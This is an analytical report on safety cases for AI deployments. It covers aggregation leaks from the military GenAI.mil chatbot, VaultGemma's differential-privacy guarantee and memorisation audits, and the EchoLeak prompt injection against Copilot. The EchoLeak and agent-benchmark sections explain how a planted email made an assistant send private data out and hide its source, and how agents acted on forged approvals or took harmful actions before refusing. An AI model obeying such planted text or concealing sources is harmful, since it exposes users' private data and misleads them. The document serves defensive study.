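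Finally, they apply the countermeasures and check whether these work. Countermeasures can themselves reveal information. If the battalion suddenly stops using the chatbot two weeks before it leaves, anyone who can see the amount of traffic may guess that something is about to happen. The doctrine recommends checking that staff are following the measures and watching the adversary's reactions to see whether the measures are working. Judging by reactions is hard with a chatbot, because a spy reading the logs has good reason not to react.

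### How three harmless answers reveal a movement

Aggregation means combining facts that are harmless on their own into something sensitive. Suppose three people ask the chatbot for help on the same day, and all the source documents are unclassified.

| User | Answer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance clerk | Four battalions, including the 9th, must have their winter equipment serviced by 15 March | Yearly maintenance |
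| Personnel clerk | Five units, including the 9th, may take no leave from 20 March to 31 May | Training or an inspection |
| Contracts officer | A contractor will load 60 bridging vehicles at Port A on 22 March | Moving equipment between depots |

The 9th is the only unit in both of the first two answers. If it is also publicly known to have about 60 bridging vehicles, an adversary who sees all three answers can guess that the 9th will leave from Port A around 22 March for somewhere cold and stay away for about ten weeks.

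A reviewer who read each answer separately would be right to pass all three, because none of them contains the secret on its own. A more careful reviewer or a more accurate classifier would pass them too, so checking the answers one at a time fails to catch the leak.

No one can check every combination of stored answers. Among *n* answers there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, or about 166 million for 1,000 answers. GenAI.mil users wrote tens of millions of prompts in its first five months. It is more practical to check whether the stored answers together reveal any item on the list of critical information, though this could miss a secret that nobody thought to list.

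An adversary might combine the facts, but an authorised user can also ask the assistant to do it. The military is connecting GenAI.mil to its War Data Platform, which brings together data on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness. In the briefing *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, Olness (2026) warns engineers that an AI that cross-references unclassified technical requirements with unclassified deployment data can quickly produce a classified picture. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a similar hypothetical from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. In it, a user asks an assistant with separately protected data on maintenance, supplies and deployments which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is a list of weaknesses that no source document contained.

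Olness tells users to take "extreme caution" when mixing datasets in a single prompt. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped the three people in the example, who each used one source and had no reason to know about the others. The advice also relies on training. Some personnel worried about a lack of guidance on data security when GenAI.mil launched, according to DefenseScoop. Olness says all users must complete training, which should help prevent obvious mistakes more than aggregation.

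### A safety claim for the battalion

Based on the doctrine's definition of a vulnerability, the safety case could claim that the chatbot does not help an adversary learn the destination, port or date in time to act when the battalion's staff use it for administration on the unclassified network. Four sub-claims could support this.

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation: prompts, files and search terms stay on authorised systems | Tests of all outgoing traffic | Staff use a public chatbot instead |
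| Permissions: nobody can get data through the chatbot that they couldn't open themselves | Test accounts that try to reach forbidden datasets | A user who may open every dataset combines them |
| Retention: few people can read stored prompts, and only for as long as necessary | Access logs, deletion tests and contract terms | A thief takes over an administrator's account |
| Output review: someone notices when answers together reveal critical information | An exercise in which a red team tries to reconstruct the plan | Reviewers see only one user's answers |

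The first two probably have the best evidence. According to Olness, the platform keeps mission data isolated, and users' queries do not train public commercial models. An assistant also inherits its user's permissions on the War Data Platform, so it can't query a dataset that the user isn't allowed to see. But permissions restrict access to sources, and the sensitive part may be a conclusion drawn from them. If the assistant draws a classified conclusion from two datasets that the user may open, classified information ends up on an unclassified network even though every permission check worked.

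Deleting prompts quickly would be best for operational security. If the battalion writes 1,000 prompts a day, a thief who copies the whole store gets 30,000 of them under a thirty-day limit and more than two million after six years. But according to ExecutiveGov, an Army memo of 26 August 2025 requires system owners to capture and manage prompts and AI-generated content as records. A safety case for an Army unit therefore can't include a promise to delete everything. It could include a promise to move old prompts to a separate store that few people can open. Time also gives some protection, since last year's sailing date is of little use to an enemy.

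Output review is the weakest of the four. The briefing by Olness is a small example of why labels are a poor basis for it, since a reviewer who went by the briefing's markings would not know whether to release it. The first slide is marked as controlled unclassified information, but every slide also describes the document as approved for public release, with the approval "pending", and the briefing is on a public website. One backup slide prints the prompt that started the AI-assisted drafting, including the names of files the assistant was to read, though nothing in the briefing looks secret.

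A red-team exercise could test the whole claim at once. One team would get a store of realistic answers plus whatever is public, and a second team only the public material. Both would try to name the unit, port and date. The difference between their results would measure the adversary's uplift from the chatbot, much as Amazon compared people with and without a model. The exercise would also catch cases where one stored answer supplies the detail missing from mostly public information, which a search of the store alone could miss.

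The four sub-claims don't cover everything. For instance, an uploaded document might contain hidden instructions that make the assistant send data elsewhere, and that risk needs its own argument.

### What an authority to operate covers

US government systems already need an approval that resembles a safety case. This approval, called an authority to operate, is a senior official's signed decision to let a system run on a government network. Under NIST's process for federal agencies, the system's team first works out how much harm would follow if someone read, altered or cut off its data. The team then chooses security controls to match, puts them in place and has an assessor test them. The official receives the results and a plan for fixing known weaknesses, and explicitly accepts the remaining risk. The Impact Level is a related judgement about the cloud service, and a system built on that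 service still needs its own authority to operate.

This process has a defined scope, tests and a named person who answers for the residual risk, which is more than most AI system cards offer. Its weakness is that outsiders rarely see the reasoning. Olness says every model on GenAI.mil has passed "rigorous security evaluations", but the public doesn't know what the assessors tried.

The process also suits databases better than language models. A database mostly returns what someone put into it, so an assessor can decide how sensitive the system is from the data it holds. A language model's output can be more sensitive than anything that went in. NIST's catalogue of controls includes operations security and protection against data mining, and the Pentagon's 2008 manual already requires its components to assess data aggregation. The official who signs therefore has grounds to ask about inference,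 but there is no accepted test of how much a model can infer from a given collection of data.

Model behaviour is also harder to test than an access rule. An assessor can test an access rule by requesting a forbidden dataset from a test account and seeing whether the system blocks the request. But an assistant that declines to combine two permitted datasets may still combine them when the user words the question differently, so one refusal is weak evidence. The assessor would need many attempts by people trying to get round the refusal.

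New features can make an earlier assessment out of date, and the Pentagon plans to add features to ChatGPT Mil over time, according to Vincent. The approval process includes continuous monitoring, so this need not be a problem if somebody treats a new feature as a reason to reassess the system. MeriTalk describes a private-sector case in which human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. An organisation that had approved WhatsApp when it was only a messaging service would not have assessed the assistant.

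### Government files in public ChatGPT

The defeater for network separation is that staff use a public chatbot instead, and this seems to have happened at the US agency that defends civilian government networks. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT* repeats the main details. The files were marked "for official use only" but not classified. The uploads set off automated alerts, and in August senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reviewed whether they had caused any harm. The officials have not made the outcome public.

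CISA confirmed only part of this. Its spokeswoman said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", that the use was short-term and limited, and that he last used it in mid-July 2025. Coyer reports in *Cyber chief turns to ChatGPT as public AI tools tempt executives* that the agency also said he had a temporary exception to its block on the service. The account of what he uploaded comes from unnamed officials. On 5 February, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask Gottumukkala whether the reports were accurate. He requested a list of the files and a copy of the internal review, and asked whether anyone had told OpenAI to remove the files. There seems to have been no public reply. Gottumukkala's use of the public service is therefore well established, but the report about the files, though credible, is unconfirmed.

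The Independent suggests that the upload could have exposed the material to nearly a billion users. That seems unlikely, since a file one person uploads does not automatically become available to everyone else. The more definite problem is that a copy would be on a company's computers, where the government can't control who reads it or be sure it has been deleted.

No test of the model would have found this problem. ChatGPT may have summarised the contracts perfectly and refused every dangerous request. The failure lay in who got an exception, what that person could upload and what happened after the alerts. A reviewer could test those things with little effort by uploading dummy files with the same markings from an exempt account. If the system only sends an alert, the file will have left the network before anyone reads the alert.

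The reviewer should also ask who can refuse the head of the agency an exception. One unnamed official told Politico that Gottumukkala had forced CISA to give him access. Even if that account is unfair to him, a rule is a weak safeguard when junior staff have to enforce it against their own director.

### Defence standards and the case for speed

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, think the military is accepting AI on terms it would not accept for other equipment. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the risk thresholds that engineers still use to judge defence and safety-critical systems back to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. No government has agreed equivalent thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used looser terms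 and methods of their own instead, which the paper calls "safety revisionism", and that warnings of an arms race make the lower standard look necessary. They want foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath products like ChatGPT, to meet the assurance standards that already apply to defence systems.

The criticism that thresholds are vague is hard to dispute. Researchers have suggested widely different numerical thresholds for AI, and companies rely on words like "significantly". This vagueness is also a good reason not to treat a company's CBRN evaluation as evidence that its model is fit for military use, since the two have little to do with each other.

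The argument is harder to apply to operational security, where joint doctrine asks a commander to compare costs and harms for a particular operation instead of setting a numerical standard. Read strictly, Khlaaf and West's demand would therefore require somebody to make that comparison for GenAI.mil and take responsibility for it, rather than require the platform to meet a failure rate. This is difficult with 1.7 million users, because the official who authorises the platform can't know about every battalion's plans, and a battalion commander probably can't change how the platform stores prompts. One solution would be to let commanders restrict web search, datasets or log access for their own units during a sensitive period, provided the restrictions didn't themselves attract attention.

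Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay is harmful too. An official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" to deploy new capabilities faster than adversaries could adapt. The department says that AI has cut many tasks from months to days. According to MeriTalk, one Army team reduced a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. These are the users' own figures, and they don't account for harm from mistakes or leaks, but time savings on that scale would justify some risk.

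Existing security procedures are also an imperfect baseline. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated classification procedures were endangering the department's mission. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that he ordered a limited AI-aided classification service within 180 days. An earlier Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. AI may well help with that backlog, but if the new tool reviews documents one at a time, it will have the same difficulty with aggregation as a human reviewer.

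The CISA episode provides the best argument for speed. People who find chatbots useful will look for a way to use them, and an approved assistant on a protected network is much safer than a public one. This supports quickly giving staff a secure chatbot for drafting and summarising. It is a weaker argument for connecting that chatbot to the War Data Platform just as quickly, because hardly anyone could assemble that much military data in a public chatbot, and the connection makes aggregation so easy.

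## VaultGemma and the mathematical limit on leaked training data

According to Olness, the military's chatbot platform keeps users' queries out of the training data for public commercial models. This matters because a language model can repeat parts of its training data word for word to anyone who prompts it the right way.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small open-weight model with a mathematically proven limit on how much anyone can learn from it about any one passage of its training text. The proof covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, whereas most of the evidence in the earlier cases comes from tests, which cover only the attacks somebody tried. However, the proof supports a narrower claim than the word "private" suggests.

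### How a model repeats its training text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most text follows patterns that the model can learn from thousands of other passages. A phone number doesn't, so the model can predict it only by memorising it. Each time the number appears in training, the model's parameters shift slightly towards producing it. After enough repetitions, the model may produce the number when someone types the words that came before it.

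A model is much more likely to leak text that is repeated in its training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 50 email addresses and phone numbers in the text they used to fine-tune Google's Gemma 2 2B. They recovered none when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten times and 98% at fifty.

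Planted test strings, or "canaries", go back to *The Secret Sharer* (2018), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The tester puts a random code into the training text, then checks how likely the trained model considers it compared with every other code of the same form. If *R* is the set of possible codes, and the true one has rank 1 when the model considers it the likeliest, then:

exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank

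A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. If the model has learned nothing about the true code, that code typically ranks around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of 1. At rank 10 the exposure is about 10, and at rank 1 it is 13.3, the maximum. A nine-digit code has a maximum of about 30, so scores for codes of different lengths aren't comparable.

Exposure is useful as an early warning because it can rise before the model prints the code, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it this way. But it is a poor guide to which secrets will come out. In tests by Noor and colleagues, a recovered secret had a higher exposure than an unrecovered one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

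*Leak It* (2026) tested the usual advice to remove duplicate documents before training. It compared a model with a version trained on deduplicated text and found no detectable reduction in leaked identifiers, perhaps because the same address can appear in many otherwise different documents. The paper concludes that differential privacy is the only defence with a guarantee.

### What ε and δ promise

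Differential privacy compares two training runs whose data differ in one record. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ the two datasets, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*:

*P*[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × *P*[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means that the record hardly changes which model comes out. δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

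Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, and the guarantee is relative to a training run in which that sequence contributes nothing.

Suppose an attacker studies the model and announces whether a particular sequence was in the training data. Take *S* to be all the models that would make the attacker answer yes. The left side of the formula is then the rate of true detections, and the probability on the right is the rate of false alarms:

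true detections ≤ *e*² × false alarms + δ ≈ 7.4 × false alarms

An attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate can therefore identify at most about 7.4% of the sequences Google trained on. This holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and every other sequence in the training data.

The same inequality limits the extraction of training data. Suppose one training sequence contains a random nine-digit number. If the model wasn't trained on that sequence, an attacker who uses it to guess the number will be right one time in a billion. If it was, the attacker will still be right at most about 7.5 times in a billion.

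For other questions, an ε of 2 is less reassuring, because someone who was 50% sure that a sequence was in the data could become about 88% sure. The δ, taken alone, would also permit a procedure that published one sequence in nine billion outright, and the 13 trillion tokens of training data make up almost 13 billion sequences. The noise that Google used doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but a reviewer would probably still prefer a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

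Publishing the weights does not weaken the guarantee, because retraining the model cannot reveal more about the original sequences unless that information comes from another source. Google's limit on leakage will still hold in ten years, whereas OpenAI had to estimate what attackers could turn gpt-oss into, and that estimate may become outdated.

### Clip, add noise, keep count

Google trained VaultGemma with a method called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which changes ordinary training in a few places:

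1. Draw a random batch of training sequences, each with the same small chance of selection. VaultGemma's batches averaged 517,989 sequences.
2. For each sequence separately, calculate its gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would help it predict that sequence.
3. Clip the gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit, so that no sequence can have an unusually large influence.
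4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise. For VaultGemma, the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.61 times the clipping limit.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.
6. Repeat, in this case 100,000 times, and use accounting software to calculate the total ε and δ.

The noise in step 4 is surprisingly small. If attackers could see a single update and knew that a sequence might be in that batch, they could detect it about 24% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate, which is well above the final limit. Much of the protection comes from selecting sequences at random. With 13 trillion tokens of training data, a sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch, so it enters only about four of the 100,000 batches, and the attacker doesn't know which ones.

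Large batches also make the model better. Training adds noise once per batch, however many sequences the batch contains, so a pattern shared by thousands of sequences stands out while a detail from one of them gets lost. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models the trade-off between computing power, privacy and ability. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), concludes that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

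Clipping without noise is not a reliable substitute for using both. When Noor and colleagues tried it on Gemma 3 1B, they recovered 83% of the secrets that appeared fifty times, compared with 62% when they used neither clipping nor noise.

The proof applies to the training procedure as written, so it may not hold for the model if the code contains a mistake. Google used its own open-source library for the clipping and noise. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the library, says that the components of private training have to fit together tightly, and that existing training software makes this hard to get right and hard to audit. A full safety case for VaultGemma would need evidence about the code as well as the mathematics. It would also have to mention that Google built the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, without differential privacy.

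### Secrets that appear more than once

The guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears in several sequences. Removing two sequences means applying the inequality twice, so the factor *e*² becomes *e*⁴. In general, the effective ε for *k* sequences is 2*k*. The table shows how this changes both limits calculated above.

| Sequences containing the secret | Effective ε | Most detections at 1% false alarms | Best chance of guessing a random nine-digit number |
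|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 1 in 130 million |
| 2 | 4 | 55% | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 6 | No useful limit | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | No useful limit | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | No useful limit | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | No useful limit | 1 in 2 |

With five copies, the factor is *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the formula does not rule out an attacker detecting practically all such secrets. A long random number still has some protection at that point, but a real phone number has less because an attacker who knows the area code has fewer possibilities to try.

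Google's data preparation creates such repeats. According to the technical report, a document could appear up to seven times, although fewer than three was normal for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. A long document can also be split across several sequences.

These are worst-case limits. When the effective ε is high, the secret may not leak, but the proof no longer rules out a leak, so the developer needs other evidence.

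How much the guarantee protects also depends on what the attacker wants to learn. Suppose an attacker knows that a medical record was in the training data and wants to know whether its test result was positive or negative. The attacker is comparing two versions of a sequence, whereas the guarantee compares a sequence with a blank. If the two results were equally likely beforehand, the limit allows the attacker to guess correctly up to 93% of the time. In some audits of small models trained with differential privacy, *Beyond Membership* (2025) found more leakage than the usual bound for adding or removing a record allows.

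### People, inferences and text supplied later

Most people care about their own privacy, but VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence, and someone who has written a blog for ten years may have text in thousands of sequences. Google acknowledges in its announcement that a guarantee for each user would be better where a developer can match data to users, which is hard to do for text from the open web. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that even a guarantee for each user can fail. If five colleagues all mention the same person's illness in their emails, removing any one colleague's messages leaves the secret in the other four colleagues' messages.

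The guarantee doesn't cover facts that a model infers from many sources, much as someone could work out a battalion's movements from three harmless answers. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide information that many training sequences support. Otherwise, it could not learn that Paris is the capital of France. But the method treats a widely repeated rumour about a private individual the same way as a well-known fact.

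Private training also does not protect text that people supply later, including documents an assistant retrieves to answer a question. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this by giving 1,500 new passages to GPT-2, a small model, after fine-tuning it privately. The model's internal calculations alone were enough to identify every passage, however strict the privacy setting.

### What the protection costs

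The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Harder school science (ARC-C) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
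| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That is a little generous, since GPT-2 was nearly six years old and still did clearly better on two of the six tests. But Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe, so privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

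The largest loss is in trivia, which makes sense because training that hides a phone number mentioned once also hides an obscure fact mentioned once. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma had probably seen these articles in training, whereas GPT-2 predates them all. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, but in a separate test the humans also found more false claims from a privately trained model.

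A privately trained model tends to replace a missing fact with a false one instead of leaving it out. For a hospital, this could be worse than a small risk of leakage. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts and found that it learned none of them with an ε of 13 or less, even after 900 repetitions. The experiment was small, and VaultGemma clearly does learn common facts with a stricter ε, presumably because its batches and dataset are enormous.

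### Testing the guarantee from outside

An auditor can turn the inequality round. If an attack achieves a certain rate of true detections and false alarms, then ε must be at least:

ln((true detections − δ) / false alarms)

An attack that found 20% of the training sequences with a 1% false alarm rate would imply an ε of at least 3.0, which would prove that something was wrong with VaultGemma's guarantee of 2. An attack that found 5% at the same rate would imply an ε of at least 1.6, which is consistent with the guarantee, but a better attack might find more. An audit can therefore refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it. Careful auditors also allow for sampling error, and *SnapAudit* (2025) sets out a method for doing so.

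The best audits plant many strings in the training data before training and then check which ones the attack detects. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how these audits have gone from needing thousands of training runs to needing only one, but the auditor still needs access before training begins. Outsiders have VaultGemma's weights and a description of the method, but they have no list of the training sequences and planted no strings in the data. They could test whether the model recognises a text they suspect Google used, but *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a positive result may only mean that the model was trained on something very similar.

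Google tested the finished model by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no matches, even when it allowed 10% of the text to differ, while every ordinary Gemma model had some. This is good evidence that the training worked broadly as intended. If the sample was representative, finding no matches is still consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a million, or nearly 40,000 sequences across the whole dataset. The technical report doesn't mention an outside audit before release, and no outside audit of the training run seems to have appeared since.

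Noor and colleagues provide the closest thing to one, although they tested what happens when someone else fine-tunes the model. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, each between one and fifty times, and fine-tuned VaultGemma and three ordinary models on it. They assumed that an attacker knew the words before each secret. With normal fine-tuning, they recovered 45.8% of the secrets that appeared fifty times in VaultGemma's fine-tuning data. Google's guarantee covers only the original training data, so this result doesn't contradict it. But a company that fine-tuned VaultGemma on customer records because of its reputation for privacy could easily assume that the guarantee covered those records too.

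The researchers fine-tuned the four models privately with an ε of 5 and recovered nothing from any of them in 9,600 attempts. The mathematical limit can't explain this result for the secrets repeated fifty times, because their effective ε is 250. The noise evidently protected those secrets far better than the proof guarantees, at least against the fairly simple attacks in the study.

But VaultGemma was also no longer very useful. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 32% on a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, which is about what guessing would give. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell only from 87% to 74%.

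No larger model with fully private pretraining seems to have appeared by late 2026. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, and Sinha's 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, also concentrates on fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning is cheaper than private pretraining and gives a more capable model, but it leaves the original training data unprotected. Google warns in its technical report that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. For a company that mainly wants to protect its customers' records, private fine-tuning of an ordinary model is probably still the better choice, as long as the company claims protection only for those records.

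## EchoLeak and private documents that leave through an assistant

Private training limits what a model can reveal about its training data, but an office assistant also handles private documents that it never trained on. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mail, files and chats and gives whatever looks relevant to a language model, which writes the answer. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send some of this material outside the organisation without the employee clicking on anything.

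The company named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is officially listed as CVE-2025-32711. It could expose data without anyone inside the organisation making a mistake, unlike leaks that happen when staff paste secrets into a public chatbot.

### How an email could give orders

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stretch of text. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows instructions in text that it should only have read. The attack is indirect if the attacker plants the text in a web page, file or email that the assistant later retrieves. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that software can check a database query against a fixed format, but ordinary language has no such format.

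EchoLeak combined access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a channel through which data could leave. Willison's (2025) blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker's email sat in an employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and the search retrieved the email along with internal material. The email's instructions then led the model to put the most sensitive details it could find into a part of the answer that the employee's browser would automatically load from outside.

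The "zero-click" attack still required someone to use Copilot and the search to retrieve the attacker's email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing the email to seem relevant to many routine workplace topics.

### Severity, repair and harm

Aim's research group, Aim Labs, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft had partly fixed it by April and finished in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

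Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both judged that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was "total", but recorded no exploitation, according to the flaw's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database (2025).

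Nobody is known to have lost data. The discoverers' report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), states that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because the email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. Detection can be even harder when the request comes from the provider's servers, as it did with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that case, a customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing.

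Before EchoLeak, Willison had already seen its basic method in about a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email also led the assistant to gather private data and prepare it for an attacker, though the user still had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, so it knew about this kind of leak before Aim Labs found a version that needed no click. Ravia's description of EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind therefore seems overstated, as does Reddy and Gujral's statement that earlier prompt injections were largely considered theoretical.

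### The claim that failed

A safety case for Copilot would have needed to claim something like "no text from outside the organisation can cause private data to leave the organisation through the assistant". Microsoft had several safeguards that could have supported this claim, and each relied on its own assumption.

| Safeguard | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | It recognises instructions meant for the assistant | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
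| Removal of outside links from answers | It recognises every way of writing a link | Some ways got through |
| List of addresses the browser may contact | Approved services don't pass data on to others | A Microsoft Teams service did |
| References to sources | The employee can see which email shaped the answer | Copilot followed an instruction to leave the email out |

All four assumptions failed, but the safeguards were needed only because the model that read the stranger's email also had access to the employee's private files, and nothing reliably stopped it from treating the email as a command. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation": untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Checking permissions would not have helped, because the employee was entitled to open every file involved. Military assistants that inherit their users' permissions could have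 the same weakness.

Several imperfect safeguards can be weaker together than they look, because an attacker can get past one, keep that method and start on the next. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would succeed, but that calculation doesn't account for an attacker who works through them in turn, as Aim Labs did. The first version of its attack needed the employee to click a link, a later one needed the employee to accept an invitation to a website, and the final version needed neither.

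### How much can clean tests prove?

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on *n* requests and finds no leaks. If each request has the same independent probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

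*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about one in 1,000. If the assistant handles a million requests a day, that still permits 1,000 leaks a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't establish that. Lowering the limit to one leak a day would take 3 million clean trials, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion. (The limit for VaultGemma's clean samples follows from the same rule.)

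The rule also applies only if the trials are a random sample of the requests the assistant will receive, and an attacker does not choose requests at random. Suppose only one possible email in a billion causes a leak. A test on randomly chosen emails will almost certainly miss it, and the developer can correctly report that the leak rate for randomly chosen emails is below one in 1,000. An attacker who finds that one email can still send it to 10,000 employees in an afternoon.

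A red team is a better test because its members look for the email that works. But its attempts are not independent, so if 30 testers make 100 attempts each and every attempt fails, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000. By the same rule, up to about 10% of equally skilled attackers might succeed in the same amount of time, which would not reassure an organisation with thousands of potential attackers.

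### Attacks on agents in 2026

An agent is an assistant that can also act, for instance by sending emails or changing files, so it can leak data in more ways. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker developed the attacks, and people reviewed them. The benchmark contains 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks whether the harm happened in the simulated service.

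When a third party planted the instructions, agents built with Google's development kit were the most vulnerable, and 55.7% of attacks on them succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most robust, but about a quarter of attacks on it still succeeded. These rates cover every kind of harm in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues report that agents were especially weak where they had to follow information through several steps, as in data theft, and in email, messaging and calendar services. The agents were better at refusing to produce plainly harmful content, perhaps because developers train models to refuse it.

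The rates don't predict how often an email from a stranger will succeed, because the researchers had already optimised the attacks against a stand-in agent. The rates may be too low for a prepared attacker, who could keep adjusting the attack to one company's assistant. Some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer their makers' best.

Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out the harmful action and then refused. A tester who read only the final reply would count this as a success for the safeguards, although the data had already leaked. In another example, a forged email thread made it look as if the user had approved sharing confidential records, and the agent sent them. An approval step therefore protects data only if the user consents through a separate button or screen, where text that the agent reads can't fake that consent.

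Warnings in an agent's instructions made attacks less successful but did not stop them all. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong protection also needs controls outside the model, in the software that carries out its actions.

### Taking away one of the three ingredients

This kind of leak requires an assistant to have access to private data, take in text from outside, and have a way to send data out. If any one of these is missing, the leak can't happen, however cleverly the attacker writes. This is what the first section calls an inability argument, applied to the whole system. Like VaultGemma's proof, it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

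The most direct approach is to remove the outward channel. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. Users lose a convenience, but the assistant can still read everything it needs. It is hard to find every channel, including ones that look harmless. If an assistant may open any of 1,024 approved pages and an attacker can see which one it opens, each visit can reveal 10 bits of information, so three visits could convey a nine-digit number.

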